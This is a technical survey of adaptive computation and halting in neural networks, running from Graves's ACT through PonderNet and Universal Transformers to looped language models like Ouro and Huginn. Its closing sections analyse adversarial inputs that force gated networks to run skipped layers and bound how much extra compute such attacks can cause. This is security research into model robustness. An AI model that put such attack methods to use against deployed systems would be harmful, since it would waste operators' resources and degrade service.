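$$s = \sum_{n=1}^{N-1} h_n s_n + R\,s_N$$

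Suppose that the first three scores are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ the threshold is 0.99, and the network stops after three steps:

| Step | Score | Running total | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 (the remainder) |

The third score only has to be large enough to cross the threshold, so the weights would be the same if it were 0.4 or 0.9.

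Unlike a soft skip gate, ACT can blend results and still save computation, because every step after $N$ has a weight of exactly 0 and the program never runs it.

Averaging assumes that a mixture of two states represents something between them. Graves thought this reasonable because neural networks' internal representations often behave this way. He also expected the weight to settle on a single step as training went on, in which case the assumption wouldn't matter.

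### The ponder cost

With no limit on steps, a network tends to run for as long as possible, since extra steps help it avoid errors. Graves therefore added a penalty to the training loss. For each item the ponder cost is the number of steps plus the remainder, and the total loss is

$$\hat{L} = L + \tau \sum_t \rho_t, \qquad \rho_t = N_t + R_t$$

where $L$ is the prediction loss, $t$ runs over the items in the sequence and $\tau$, the time penalty, sets the price of computation. In the example the ponder cost is 3 + 0.3 = 3.3.

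The penalty includes the remainder $R$ because the step count $N$ alone, like a yes-or-no gate, gives no useful gradient. Raising any score before the last by 0.01 lowers $R$ by 0.01. Training treats $N$ as a constant and pushes $R$ down, which raises the earlier scores until their total crosses the threshold one step sooner.

The prediction loss can push the other way. For each step before the last, the gradient is

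$$\frac{\partial \hat{L}}{\partial h_n} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,(y_n - y_N) + \frac{\partial L}{\partial s}\,(s_n - s_N) - \tau$$

where $y_n$ is the output after step $n$, and $y$ and $s$ are the averages. Raising $h_n$ moves weight from the last step to step $n$, and the first two terms measure how this affects the prediction. Suppose that in the example each unit of weight moved from step 3 to step 2 raises the loss by 0.05, and that $\tau$ is 0.01. The gradient for the second score is then 0.04, so training lowers that score and gives more weight to step 3. If the second score falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the total after three steps is only 0.9, and the network runs a fourth. An attacker who can compute these slopes can also use them to look for inputs with low scores and many steps.

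The last step's own score has a gradient of zero, because the remainder has replaced it.

### Where the cost jumps

The ponder cost changes smoothly only while the number of steps stays the same. If the first and third scores are still 0.2 and 0.6 but the second is 0.789, the total after two steps is 0.989, just short of the threshold, so the network runs a third step. The remainder is then 0.011 and the ponder cost is 3.011.

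If the second score rises from 0.789 to 0.79, the total after two steps is exactly 0.99 and the network stops there. The remainder is the 0.8 left after the first step, so the ponder cost is 2.8. Raising one score by 0.001 has lowered the cost by 0.211, whereas the slope just before the jump implied a fall of 0.001. The blended state hardly changes, because step 2's weight rises only from 0.789 to 0.8 and step 3's weight was only 0.011.

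The jump equals 1 minus the score of the step that becomes the last. If the first score is 0.9 and the second rises from 0.089 to 0.09, the ponder cost drops from 3.011 to 2.1. ACT is therefore differentiable almost everywhere, meaning at every combination of scores except those where the step count changes. Graves at first described the ponder cost as smooth, and in a later version of his paper he thanks five researchers for pointing out the mistake. He ignores the jumps during training.

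He also tried a penalty on the expected number of steps, which avoided this problem. It treated each score as the probability of stopping at that step if the network had not stopped already. The trained networks learned to "cheat", as he put it, by producing a first score just below the threshold, then zeros, and a high score only at the end. For example, with scores of 0.98 at step 1, 1 at step 10 and zero in between, the expected number of steps is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18, although the network runs ten. The tenth step has a weight of only 0.02, but the network made its later states and outputs so large that they dominated the average.

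### What the recurrent networks learned

Graves tested ACT on four artificial tasks and one real one, training 20 networks for each value of $\tau$. In the parity task, the network received 64 numbers at once and had to report whether the count of ones was odd or even. Without ACT, it was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With $\tau$ at 0.03 or below, the average error was under 5%. In a task that chained up to ten logical operations per item, ACT reduced the share of sequences with any mistake from about 20% to almost zero.

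Networks often took more steps on harder problems. When adding numbers of up to five digits, the networks that used the least computation took about one more step for each extra digit. Steps matched difficulty less closely on other tasks. For example, some networks took more than ten steps to evaluate a single logical operation, while others took fewer steps to evaluate several. On a sorting task, adaptive computation time cut the error from about 12% to 6%, but the best networks used roughly nine times as much computation as those without it.

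The task with real data was to predict the next character of Wikipedia text. ACT made little difference to accuracy, and the networks took few extra steps. They took these mostly at spaces between words, and took more steps at each comma or full stop than at a space. They took no extra steps on unpredictable strings such as ID numbers, where more computation wouldn't have helped.

In all these experiments, ACT added computation to a network that would otherwise have taken one step per item. The results therefore show that extra steps helped, but not whether choosing the number of steps for each input helped too. In *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto (2018) tested this by comparing ACT with a network that repeated every item a fixed number of times. Two repeats were enough for parity, and the network learned the task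 in 22,000 training steps, against 53,000 for the fastest ACT network. For addition, three repeats were enough, while the ACT network that solved the task with the fewest steps per item averaged five.

Evidence from language is more favourable to ACT, though the gains are small. Neumann, Stenetorp and Riedel (2016), in *Learning to Reason with Adaptive Computation*, used ACT in a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The adaptive model took five steps on average and was right 82.7% of the time, compared with 81.7% for a fixed four steps and 81.0% for a fixed eight. A simpler model with no repeated steps and less than half the parameters reached 83.8% in their tests. In an ablation of a deeper model, *Beyond Memorization* (2025) found that ACT either gave more exact answers than a fixed three steps or did as well with fewer steps.

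### Choosing the time penalty

The main weakness Graves named is that the network's behaviour is very sensitive to $\tau$, and nobody knows in advance what value to use. Fojo and colleagues' results on an addition task show how narrow the useful range can be. At $\tau = 0.1$ the network stopped after one step and failed. At 0.01 it averaged five steps and solved the task, and at 0.001 it averaged nearly twelve and failed again. Neumann and colleagues found that the best value also changed when they replaced another part of their model.

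In *Differentiable Adaptive Computation Time for Visual Reasoning*, Eyzaguirre and Soto (2020) added ACT to a network that answers questions about pictures, usually in 12 reasoning steps, and found that the penalty had almost no effect. Even with no penalty, the network averaged only 3.2 steps. On a second set of questions, the average stayed between 2.0 and 2.3 steps whether the penalty weight $\tau$ was 0.01 or zero.

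They blamed the abrupt cut-off and proposed a version without one, called DACT. It runs every step during training and stops early only in use. Each step outputs its own answer and an uncertainty between 0 and 1, and the product of the uncertainties so far limits how much any later step can change the combined answer. The network stops once the second most likely answer can no longer overtake the first, even if every remaining step favours it. On the second set of questions, DACT's average rose from 1.6 to 3.7 steps as the penalty fell. Accuracy hardly changed, because the questions gained little from extra steps.

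### Halting separately at each position in an image

A residual network resembles a recurrent one in that each block makes a small correction to a running list of numbers. Figurnov, Collins and colleagues (2016), in *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks*, used this similarity to apply ACT to images. Their 101-layer network has four groups of 3, 4, 23 and 3 residual blocks. Each block outputs a halting score. When the total within a group reaches the threshold, the network skips the rest of the group and passes on the weighted average. The last block of a group always has a score of 1.

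The spatial version, SACT, keeps a separate running total of scores for each position in the grid that represents the image. Each score depends on the data at that position, the data immediately around it, and an average over the whole image. When a position halts, later blocks copy its values forward unchanged and can still use them to compute neighbouring positions. The group ends when every position has halted. For example, the network can run two blocks on a patch of sky and twenty on a bird in front of it.

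Residual networks have a training problem that recurrent ones don't. A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, so even a rarely used late step stays well trained. Each block of a residual network has its own weights, so if the network stops early at the start of training, the last blocks of each group learn nothing, and then there is no reason to run them. Figurnov and colleagues avoided this by starting from a fully trained network and setting the halting unit's bias to −3. This made the initial scores about 0.05, low enough that the network would run about twenty blocks before stopping. Like Graves, they ignored the jumps in the ponder cost, and they found that these did not hinder training.

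They compared each adaptive network with a static one of about the same cost, made by removing blocks. These are some of their results on ImageNet, in billions of FLOPs per image, with a multiplication and an addition counted as two operations:

| Network | Cost at 224 × 224 pixels | Accuracy | Cost at 352 × 352 pixels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full 101 layers | 15.6 | 76.01% | 38.5 | 78.37% |
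| Halting at each position ($\tau$ = 0.005) | 11.1 | 75.61% | 27.8 | 78.39% |
| Static, similar cost | 10.8 | 75.57% | 26.7 | 77.57% |
| Halting once for the whole image ($\tau$ = 0.001) | 11.5 | 75.05% | 29.5 | 77.65% |
| Static, similar cost | 11.7 | 75.69% | 28.8 | 77.73% |

At 224 pixels, the size of the training images, SACT saved 29% of the computation for a loss of 0.4 points. SkipNet saved about as much for a similar loss on a network of this depth. Removing blocks worked just as well as SACT, and halting once for the whole image did slightly worse. SACT had an advantage only on images larger than those in training, where it matched the full network with 28% less computation. Figurnov and colleagues attributed this gain to a better tolerance for changes of scale, though larger images may contain more background to skip.

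The advantage was clearer in object detection, which uses large images that are mostly background. SACT scored 29.0 on the standard accuracy measure, compared with 29.2 for the full network, while cutting computation in the main part of the network to 72% of the original amount. All these savings are in FLOPs, and turning them into shorter running times requires special code that can run a convolution at scattered positions.

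Maps of how many steps the network ran in each part of a picture also resembled maps of where people looked. Combined with people's general tendency to look at the centre, they predicted eye fixations with a score of 84.7%, where 50% is chance. That tendency alone scored 83.4%, so the network's maps added only 1.3 percentage points.

### Treating the stopping time as a random choice

ACT's halting scores look like probabilities, but the method only adds them up. Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov (2017), in *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time*, gave them a proper probabilistic meaning. In their version $h_n$ is the probability of stopping at step $n$ if the network hasn't stopped before, so the probability of stopping exactly there is

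$$p_n = h_n \prod_{j=1}^{n-1} (1 - h_j)$$

If the scores at the first three steps are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, the network stops after one step with probability 0.2, after two with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and after three with probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. It continues to a fourth step with probability 0.16.

The expected number of steps now changes smoothly with the scores. If the network must stop by step 3, raising the second score from 0.789 to 0.79 lowers the expected number from 1.9688 to 1.9680. Graves had found that his networks could evade a penalty on this expected number. The probabilistic version makes evasion harder by sampling the stopping time during training, so the network can't rely on a huge final state that has a tiny weight in every average.

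Figurnov and colleagues trained their network with the same kind of relaxed random choice as ConvNet-AIG. On CIFAR-10, this method worked with 1,344 stopping decisions per image, whereas REINFORCE lost accuracy with more than 84. The trade-off between computation and accuracy was about the same as SACT's. After training, the network could stop as soon as a single score exceeded 0.5, with almost no change in its results. Applying that rule to a network trained with SACT lowered its accuracy by at least five points, because SACT's scores were not close to 0 or 1.

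### PonderNet

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, used the same conditional probabilities but changed what the network learns from. ACT averages the predictions of all its steps and computes one loss for the average. PonderNet computes a loss for each step's own prediction and then averages the losses:

$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N} p_n\,\mathcal{L}(y, \hat y_n) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, p_G(\lambda_p)\big)$$

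Here $\hat y_n$ is the prediction after step $n$ and $y$ is the right answer. Suppose the right answer is 10 and two equally weighted steps predict 0 and 20. Their average is 10, so ACT's error is zero. With a squared error, PonderNet's loss is 100, which pushes each step towards a good answer on its own.

The second term replaces the ponder cost. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $p_G$ is the geometric distribution that results when the chance of stopping at every step, if the network has not already stopped, is $\lambda_p$. With $\lambda_p = 0.2$, the probability of stopping after exactly one step is 0.2, after two 0.16 and after three 0.128, and the average is five steps. The term draws the network towards that average and keeps some probability on every number of steps, so that training continues to explore alternatives. The constant $\beta$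 sets the term's strength.

This design addresses several faults of ACT:

- The loss has no jumps, and its gradient is exact. In ACT, training reaches the number of steps only through the remainder, which gives a biased gradient.
- The setting $\lambda_p$ has a plain meaning, since $1/\lambda_p$ is the average number of steps before training adjusts it. The time penalty $\tau$ has no such interpretation.
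- The answer comes from a single step, so the network doesn't depend on averages of its states being meaningful.

On the parity task, PonderNet was more accurate than ACT and used fewer steps. Of the values of $\lambda_p$ that Banino and colleagues tried, PonderNet failed only with 0.9, which sets a target average of just over one step. When they set $\lambda_p$ to 0.1, for a target average of ten steps, training reduced the average to about three. ACT solved the task for only a few values of $\tau$, and its results varied widely between runs.

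*PonderNet: Learning to Ponder* also trained networks on strings with up to 48 relevant numbers and tested them on strings with 49 to 96. On the test strings, PonderNet increased its average number of steps from about three to five and was almost always right, while ACT did no better than guessing.

PonderNet has its own drawbacks. It decides when to stop by drawing a random number at each step, so the same input can take two steps on one run and six on the next. During training, the network has to keep running steps until the total probability of having stopped reaches 95%, even if it would usually stop much earlier. It's also hard to use several PonderNet modules in one network, because training must consider every combination of their stopping times, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of modules. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*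 (2026) found that the random stopping rule made one looped language model's predictions clearly worse.

### Universal Transformers

ACT reached language models through the Universal Transformer. An ordinary transformer passes text through a stack of different blocks. *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) replaced the stack with a single block that the model applies repeatedly, and gave each token its own halting unit. When a token halts, the model copies its state forward unchanged, and other tokens can still read it through attention. The process ends when every token has halted or the model reaches a maximum number of steps.

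In Dehghani and colleagues' published code, the block still processes every token at every step, then discards the results for tokens that have already halted. The amount of arithmetic therefore depends on how many steps the slowest token in the text takes.

"Universal Transformers" used adaptive computation time (ACT) more to improve accuracy than to save computation. On simple reading puzzles, the model averaged 2.3 steps per token when the answer required one fact from the story, 3.1 when it required two and 3.8 when it required three. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the model with ACT averaged 8.2 steps and had a perplexity of 142, where lower is better. Models with a fixed 6, 8 and 9 steps had perplexities of 319, 202 and 239, so the number of steps alone doesn't explain the difference. The gap in accuracy was much smaller. The model with ACT picked the right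 word 19% of the time, and the fixed models 17% or 18%. In translation, ACT made the results slightly worse.

Later work traced some of ACT's unreliability to the halting unit's starting bias. To avoid very long runs early in training, Graves recommended a bias of 1, which gives initial scores of about 0.73 and stops the network after two steps. Sapunov (2026), in *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, argues that this is a trap for problems that need many steps, because a network that always stops early never learns that more steps would help. He trained small Universal Transformers on very hard Sudoku puzzles, with a limit of 18 steps. With a starting bias of 0, which also leads to about two steps, only 4 of 13 runs learned to solve more than a fifth of the puzzles.

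Changing the bias to −3, the value that had worked for residual networks in 2016, fixed most of the failures. With the random seed that had failed every time, accuracy rose from about 4% to between 54% and 58% if the model had 8 to 32 extra memory slots. The same problem may explain why the time penalty had no effect on the picture-question networks, whose halting units also started without a bias.

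In one run, Sapunov applied the penalty from the start of training, and the model stopped after fewer than four steps and solved 4% of the puzzles. When he phased the penalty in over the first 20,000 training steps, the model used about a third fewer steps than without a penalty and still solved 57%. Models that always took 18 steps solved between 45% and 63% over three runs, compared with 56% to 58% for ACT. He attributes ACT's consistency to its averaging over steps, although the best single result came from a model with a fixed number of steps.

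These difficulties have led some developers of looped models to leave halting out of the main stage of training. *LT2* (2026), which presents a faster kind of looped transformer, gives three reasons for using a fixed number of loops at that stage. With ACT, the average number of steps can shift suddenly during training. A small change in the time penalty can make every token stop after one step or run to the limit. When tokens stop at different times, the hardware processes fewer of them per second.

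A fixed number of loops has drawbacks too. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, trained looped models to add binary numbers of up to 19 digits and tested them on numbers with 20 to 60 digits. When the number of training loops equalled the number of digits, some models handled the longer numbers well and others failed soon after 20 digits. Randomly varying the number of loops by up to five made results more consistent across models and better on average, but varying it by up to ten lowered the average again. Learning the random stopping times with REINFORCE often improved results further, but sometimes produced a method that didn't work for longer inputs.

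Ouro, a family of looped language models from 2025, keeps PonderNet's approach with changes. It learns a probability of stopping after each loop. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) describes how it then stops at the first loop where the total probability reaches a chosen threshold, which removes the randomness. Ouro also replaces the geometric prior with a uniform one, which favours no particular number of loops. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports that the uniform prior gave a lower training loss and a better balance of accuracy and computation than any of the geometric priors tried.

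## How much computation do learned halting rules save in current language models?

A looped model, such as the Universal Transformer, applies one block of layers, called the core, to each token several times. Some looped models also have a few layers that run once before the core (the prelude) and a few that run once after it (the coda). Measurements from 2026 show that stopping early on easy tokens can save much less computation on real hardware than it should in theory.

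### How Ouro and Huginn decide when to stop

Ouro comes in two versions, one with 1.4 billion parameters and 24 layers, the other with 2.6 billion parameters and 48 layers. It has no prelude or coda layers and runs the whole stack up to four times, so the smaller version can be as deep as a 96-layer model. Its developers, at ByteDance and several universities, began training with eight loops but cut the number to four when the training loss became unstable. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* reports that the two versions matched standard models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on most tests.

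Ouro stops processing a token once its total stopping probability reaches a threshold. The developers trained its halting unit, which they call an exit gate, in two stages. In the first, the gate and the language model learned together, and the uniform prior spread the probability over all four loops. Without this prior, the probability would concentrate on the last loop, because later loops usually predict a little better and so gain probability, which gives them more weight in training and improves them further.

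In the second stage, the developers froze the language model and trained only the gate, using labels based on how much each loop helped. If $I$ is the fall in a token's prediction loss since the previous loop, or zero if the loss rose, the label for continuing is

$$w = \sigma\big(50\,(I - 0.005)\big)$$

A loop that lowers the loss by 0.05 gets a label of 0.90, which means the gate's target is a 90% chance of continuing. A loop that brings no gain gets 0.44, the lowest label the formula allows, so the target chance of stopping never exceeds 56%.

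Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, has two prelude layers, a core of four layers and two coda layers. According to *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026), a token passes through 132 layers with 32 loops of the core, although the model stores only eight. Huginn has no trained gate. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), it stops looping on a token when the KL divergence between its next-token predictions after successive loops is small enough. Tokens in questions about moral scenarios took 3.5 more loops on average than those in high school mathematics questions.

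Some looped models cannot stop early. Nanbeige4.2-3B, released in 2026, always runs its layers twice. Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026) stopped it after one loop in *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, and its text degenerated and its test scores fell to zero.

### Loops predicted and loops run

Wu, Heo and Tan, researchers at Apple, measured the savings in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (October 2026). They trained looped models with 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, allowing at most eight loops, and compared two training losses. The mixture loss, like ACT's, scores one prediction made from a blend of all the loops' states. PonderNet's per-step loss scores each loop's own prediction. Both losses include a geometric prior with a mean of about three loops.

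For each model, they counted loops in three ways: the average implied by the halting unit's probabilities, the average that tokens run under the stopping rule, and the number a server runs when generating 32 texts together.

| Training loss | Parameters | Predicted | Run | Run by a batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 140M | 3.81 | 7.86 | – |
| Mixture | 370M | 3.74 | 7.76 | 8.0 (calculated) |
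| Mixture | 770M | 3.63 | 7.67 | – |
| Mixture | 1.3B | 3.61 | 7.61 | – |
| Per-step | 140M | 4.33 | 3.11 | 4.71 |
| Per-step | 370M | 4.07 | 2.83 | 4.40 |
| Per-step | 770M | 4.00 | 2.75 | 4.37 |

The mixture-trained models predicted fewer than four loops but ran nearly eight, because the prediction is an average and their stopping rule ends a token's computation only when the running total of its probabilities reaches 90%. Wu, Heo and Tan give the example of a token with 33% of its probability on the first loop and 18% on the eighth, for an average of 3.7 loops. After seven loops the total is only 82%, so the token runs all eight. The same happens to any token with more than 10% of its probability on the last loop, however low its average. With a threshold of 30%, the token in the example would stop after one loop. The per-step models used this lower threshold, so they could run fewer loops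 than they predicted.

Lowering the threshold saves more loops in the mixture-trained models but makes their predictions much worse. At a threshold of 50%, the 370M model ran three loops on average and had a loss of 1.276 bits per byte of text, where lower is better. A model of the same size with no halting unit, trained with random numbers of loops, had a loss of 1.108 when it ran three loops on every token. The mixture-trained models did worse than this comparison model once they saved more than about one loop.

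This is because the mixture loss never scores a single loop's state on its own. Even after all eight loops, predicting from the last state instead of the blend raised the loss by 0.17 to 0.20 bits per byte. For comparison, the gap between the smallest and largest models was 0.24. The same change barely raised the loss of the per-step models.

The per-step loss also needs a strong prior. With a weak one, the 370M model ran more than six loops per token even when the threshold was only 5%. Each loop's loss is weighted by its stopping probability, so training mostly improves the loops that already have a high probability. The per-step results in the table come from models with a prior ten times stronger than the weak one.

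### A batch runs until its slowest token stops

A server usually generates many texts at once, because loading a model's weights from memory often takes longer than the arithmetic for one token, and each load can be used for many tokens. In an ordinary batch, each loop processes one token from every text, and the looping continues until all of those tokens have stopped.

In a large batch, a few slow tokens are enough to remove most of the saving. If each token independently has a 5% chance of needing more than five loops, a batch of 32 has only a $0.95^{32} \approx 19\%$ chance of finishing within five. In the mixture-trained 370M model, at least 76% of tokens run all eight loops, so Wu, Heo and Tan calculated that practically every batch must run all eight too.

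When timed in batches of 32, the per-step 370M model generated text 1.6 times as fast as it did with all eight loops. If every token had run the average number of loops, the speedup would have been about 2.3. The speedup was smaller for reading a prompt, because the model processes all the prompt's tokens together. With a prompt of 2,048 tokens, it was 1.18.

When both models ran 2.83 loops on average, the per-step model's loss was 0.022 bits per byte lower than that of the model with no halting unit. When the model with no halting unit ran 4.40 loops, the number the batch required, the difference shrank to 0.001.

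Ouro lost most of its saving in the same way. At a threshold that left the prediction loss of the 2.6B version almost unchanged, tokens ran an average of 3.55 of the four loops, a saving of 11%. Batches of 32 ran an average of 3.96 loops, which reduced the saving to 1%.

### What a stopped token leaves for later ones

Generating one text at a time avoids the wait, but a token that stops early can lack data that later tokens need. For attention, the model stores lists of numbers, called keys and values, for each token and uses them when processing later tokens. A looped model such as Ouro stores a separate set for each loop. If a token stops after two loops, it has no keys and values for later tokens to use in their third loop. Mishra and colleagues point out that Ouro's published code avoids this gap by running all four loops for every token. Early exits therefore save no computation and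 only determine which loop's prediction the code uses.

They filled the gap by reusing the keys and values from the last loop each token ran. This worked on Ouro without further training and cut computation by up to 30%. The 2.6B reasoning version averaged 62.3% on six mathematics, science and coding tests with 2.83 loops per generated token, compared with 62.1% for four loops. But running three loops for every token scored 61.8%, so a fixed limit could have saved most of the same computation. Adaptive stopping helped more at lower loop counts, scoring 58.4% with an average of 2.24 loops, compared with 48.9% for a fixed two loops.

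The result of the Apple experiments also depended on how the model handled missing keys and values. When the per-step 370M model generated one text at a time, its loss was 0.035 bits per byte higher than the comparison model's if it left the missing entries empty, and 0.020 lower if it reused the last entries. Even with reuse, it did no better than a model trained to run about three loops for every token.

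Ouro's gate also distinguishes between tokens less than its design suggests. Mishra and colleagues found that nearly all tokens stopped after two or three loops, depending on the threshold, and almost none after one. They attribute this to the first training stage, which uses a prior that pushes each token separately to spread its stopping probability over all the loops, whether the token is easy or hard. In new models with 160 million parameters, they applied the prior to the average over a training batch instead, much as ConvNet-AIG applies its penalty to the average over images. Tokens then stopped at a wider range of depths, with commas and spaces among the earliest. They lacked the resources to test the change on a large model.

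### Continuous depth batching

A server can avoid waiting for slow tokens by removing finished ones from the batch between loops. This saves little time when loading the weights is the bottleneck, because a loop over 20 tokens then takes almost as long as one over 32. Continuous depth batching fills the freed places with tokens from other texts. Tokens on their first and third loops can share a batch because both loops use the same weights.

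Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *Depth-Adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching*, built the first complete version of such a scheduler. Because the gate's decision arrives only at the end of a loop, the graphics processor would sit idle while the scheduler assembled the next batch. They had the gate decide one loop in advance, which gives the scheduler time to prepare but requires every token to run at least two loops.

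With the scheduler, Ouro-1.4B generated 1.32 to 1.53 times as many tokens per second on one H100 graphics processor as it did with standard batching and all four loops. This was 96–99% of the estimated maximum for those stopping decisions. Huginn, with a limit of 16 loops, sped up by a factor of 1.30 to 1.37. The scheduler worked best on Huginn without refilling, because each new token has to go through the coda and prelude layers before it can enter the loop.

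The speedup applies only to generating text, since the scheduler reads prompts at full depth. If prompts take up a fraction $\alpha$ of the running time and generation becomes $S$ times as fast, the overall speedup is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)/S}$$

Processing the prompt took between 3.7% and 36% of the time in these tests. Making generation 1.6 times faster would make the whole run 1.57 times faster at 3.7% and 1.32 times faster at 36%.

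These results show that engineering can solve the waiting problem, but they depend on how early tokens can stop without harming the answers. The Ouro tests used a low stopping threshold of 20% and replayed decisions recorded in advance. Schwethelm and colleagues found that Ouro-1.4B kept its accuracy on school mathematics problems down to about 2.5 loops. In the Apple tests, tokens still needed 3.55 loops for the 2.6B version to predict ordinary text as well as before. An operator who cares only about the final answer to a certain kind of question can therefore save more computation than one who needs every prediction to stay the same.

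### What the trained gate contributes

A looped model can save computation by predicting well after few loops, by using its gate to give more loops to the tokens that need them, or both. Wu, Heo and Tan separated these effects by shuffling the gate's loop counts among tokens. In their per-step 140M model, this raised the loss by 0.008 bits per byte, about two fifths of its lead over the comparison model. Most of the lead came from predicting well after few loops, though part of that advantage arose because the comparison model had rarely run three loops or fewer in training.

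Ouro's gate was better at selecting which tokens to run longer. At a threshold of 5%, tokens ran 2.44 loops on average. For tokens the gate stopped after one loop, running all four would have lowered the prediction loss only from 0.67 to 0.66. For tokens it sent through all four, the loss fell from 8.34 to 3.94. Assigning the same average number of loops without regard to the token raised the overall loss by 0.30 bits per byte.

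A trained gate may still be unnecessary. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) argue that current gates both determine when to stop and set how much each loop's prediction counts during training, and that these two jobs interfere with each other. To separate them, they trained small models on arithmetic problems with a limit of six loops. Some models had a gate, while others gave each loop a fixed weight in training, with more weight on early loops, and stopped when the most likely answer scored far enough above the second. The models with fixed weights reached 95% accuracy with 1.4 loops on average, while those with a simple gate needed 2.8 and never reached 98%.

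They then froze the trained models and fitted new gates. The new gates worked well on a model trained with fixed weights but did not improve one trained jointly with a gate, because joint training had made the early loops' answers worse and no stopping rule could correct them.

The gap between the learned gate and simple halting rules was smaller on the released Ouro models. Popescu and colleagues compared the gate with rules based on confidence or convergence, using two model sizes and six tests. The best simple rule was more accurate than the gate in five of the twelve cases and used fewer loops in seven, but it did both in only three, and many of the differences were small. They reported that the 1.4B model's gate gave a speedup of 1.24 to 1.58 times on four tests and lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points.

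### Mixture-of-Depths fixes the budget in advance

Mixture-of-Depths, which Raposo and colleagues proposed in 2024, makes the amount of computation predictable by fixing it before the input arrives. A router scores the tokens at a block, and a set number with the highest scores go through it. The rest take the shortcut around it. If the limit is 25 tokens out of every 100, the block processes 25 whether the text is easy or hard, and the input affects only which 25 are chosen.

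The computation budget is fixed for a text of a given length, so an attacker can't raise it by making tokens look harder. An attacker might still push important tokens out of the block by raising the scores of others, which would make the answer worse without slowing the model. A text full of difficult tokens also gets no extra computation.

This guarantee is strongest when the model processes a whole text at once. When it generates text one token at a time, the router cannot rank the current token against later ones, which do not exist yet. If the router decides on each token separately, total computation can vary again unless the system also enforces a limit.

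### How much an attacker could take away

An attacker can add back only the loops that a halting rule saves. The mixture-trained 370M model already runs 7.76 of its eight loops, so forcing it to run all eight would raise the count by only 3%. The per-step model saves more loops. When it generates one text at a time, an attacker could multiply its loops by up to 2.8, but its running time by only about 2.1, because the prelude and coda run once regardless. In a batch of 32, the limits are 1.8 for loops and 1.6 for time, because ordinary traffic already waits for its slowest tokens. A single token that runs the maximum number of loops removes the saving for the whole batch.

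Ouro's published code provides no saving for an attacker to remove, but continuous depth batching does. When no token stopped early, Schwethelm and colleagues' scheduler ran at 95–99% of the speed of standard batching. An attacker who prevented every early exit would therefore make the server slightly slower than one without adaptive depth, and up to about 1.6 times slower than its operator expected.

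## How can a small change to an input switch skipped layers back on?

An attacker can slightly change an input so that the gates' scores cross their thresholds and the network runs layers it would have skipped. Researchers have done this to SkipNet, residual networks with halting units, and transformers that classify images. Some attacks restored nearly all the computation the gates had saved, using changes that people would be unlikely to notice. The amount of computation an attack can add depends on how much the gates normally save.

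### Why gates are easy to influence

A gate's score depends on features of the input that an attacker can change. For example, SkipNet ran more blocks on dark, blurry or enlarged images, although these properties don't determine what a picture shows.

A tiny change in a gate's score can switch on a whole block if the score reaches the threshold. For example, if the score rises from 0.49 to 0.50, the network runs a block that accounts for nearly 2% of the computation in the 110-layer SkipNet. Opening one gate can also cause later gates to open or close.

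Gates also have to be trainable, so each yes-or-no decision depends on a score that varies smoothly. An attacker who has the weights can use that score's gradient to work out how to change the pixels. Sometimes the attacker can also reuse part of the model's training loss. For example, A-ViT, an image transformer that halts each token separately, is trained with a penalty on computation, and one attack maximises that penalty.

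Ordinary training does nothing to prevent a small change to an input from switching skipped layers back on. SkipNet's second training stage rewards skipping on average over the training images. A gate might skip its block on a training photograph and run it on an almost identical copy, but the training objective would not reflect the difference because the copy isn't in the training set.

### The most an attack can add

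Suppose a static network uses $C$ units of computation per image, and gates save a fraction $s$ of that on average. The gated network then uses $(1-s)C$. If the gates themselves cost almost nothing, an attack that opens all of them raises the cost to $C$, so the amplification factor is at most

$$\frac{C}{(1-s)\,C} = \frac{1}{1-s}$$

Papers on these attacks usually report the share of the saved computation that the attack restores. If that share is $r$, the amplification factor is

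$$\frac{(1-s) + rs}{1-s} = 1 + \frac{rs}{1-s}$$

For SkipNet with recurrent gates and both stages of training, the savings that Wang and colleagues reported give these limits:

| Dataset | Computation saved | Highest possible amplification | Amplification if the attack restores half the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 37% | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| SVHN | 86% | 7.1 | 4.1 |
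| ImageNet | 30% | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The limit for SVHN is high because the 152-layer network was much larger than the task required. An ordinary 38-layer network nearly matched its accuracy, and it has no skipped layers to switch back on.

For a single image, $s$ is the fraction saved on that image, so an image that normally skips many blocks has a higher limit.

The gates' computation raises the limit further. If they use a fraction $g$ of the static network's computation, the limit becomes $(1+g)/(1-s)$, where $s$ is the net saving, counting the gates' computation. This hardly matters for SkipNet's recurrent gates, but its lighter feed-forward gates add about 12.5%. With them, the 110-layer network saved 41% on CIFAR-10, so the limit is 1.125/0.59, or about 1.9. An attack that switched every skipped layer back on would make this network do an eighth more computation than the static network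 it replaced.

### ILFO uses the gates' scores as a measure of energy

*ILFO* (Haque, Chauhan and colleagues, 2020) presented the first attack on the energy use of networks that skip part of their computation. Energy use has no gradient with respect to the input pixels, so the attack uses the network's intermediate outputs, such as gate scores, as a stand-in for it.

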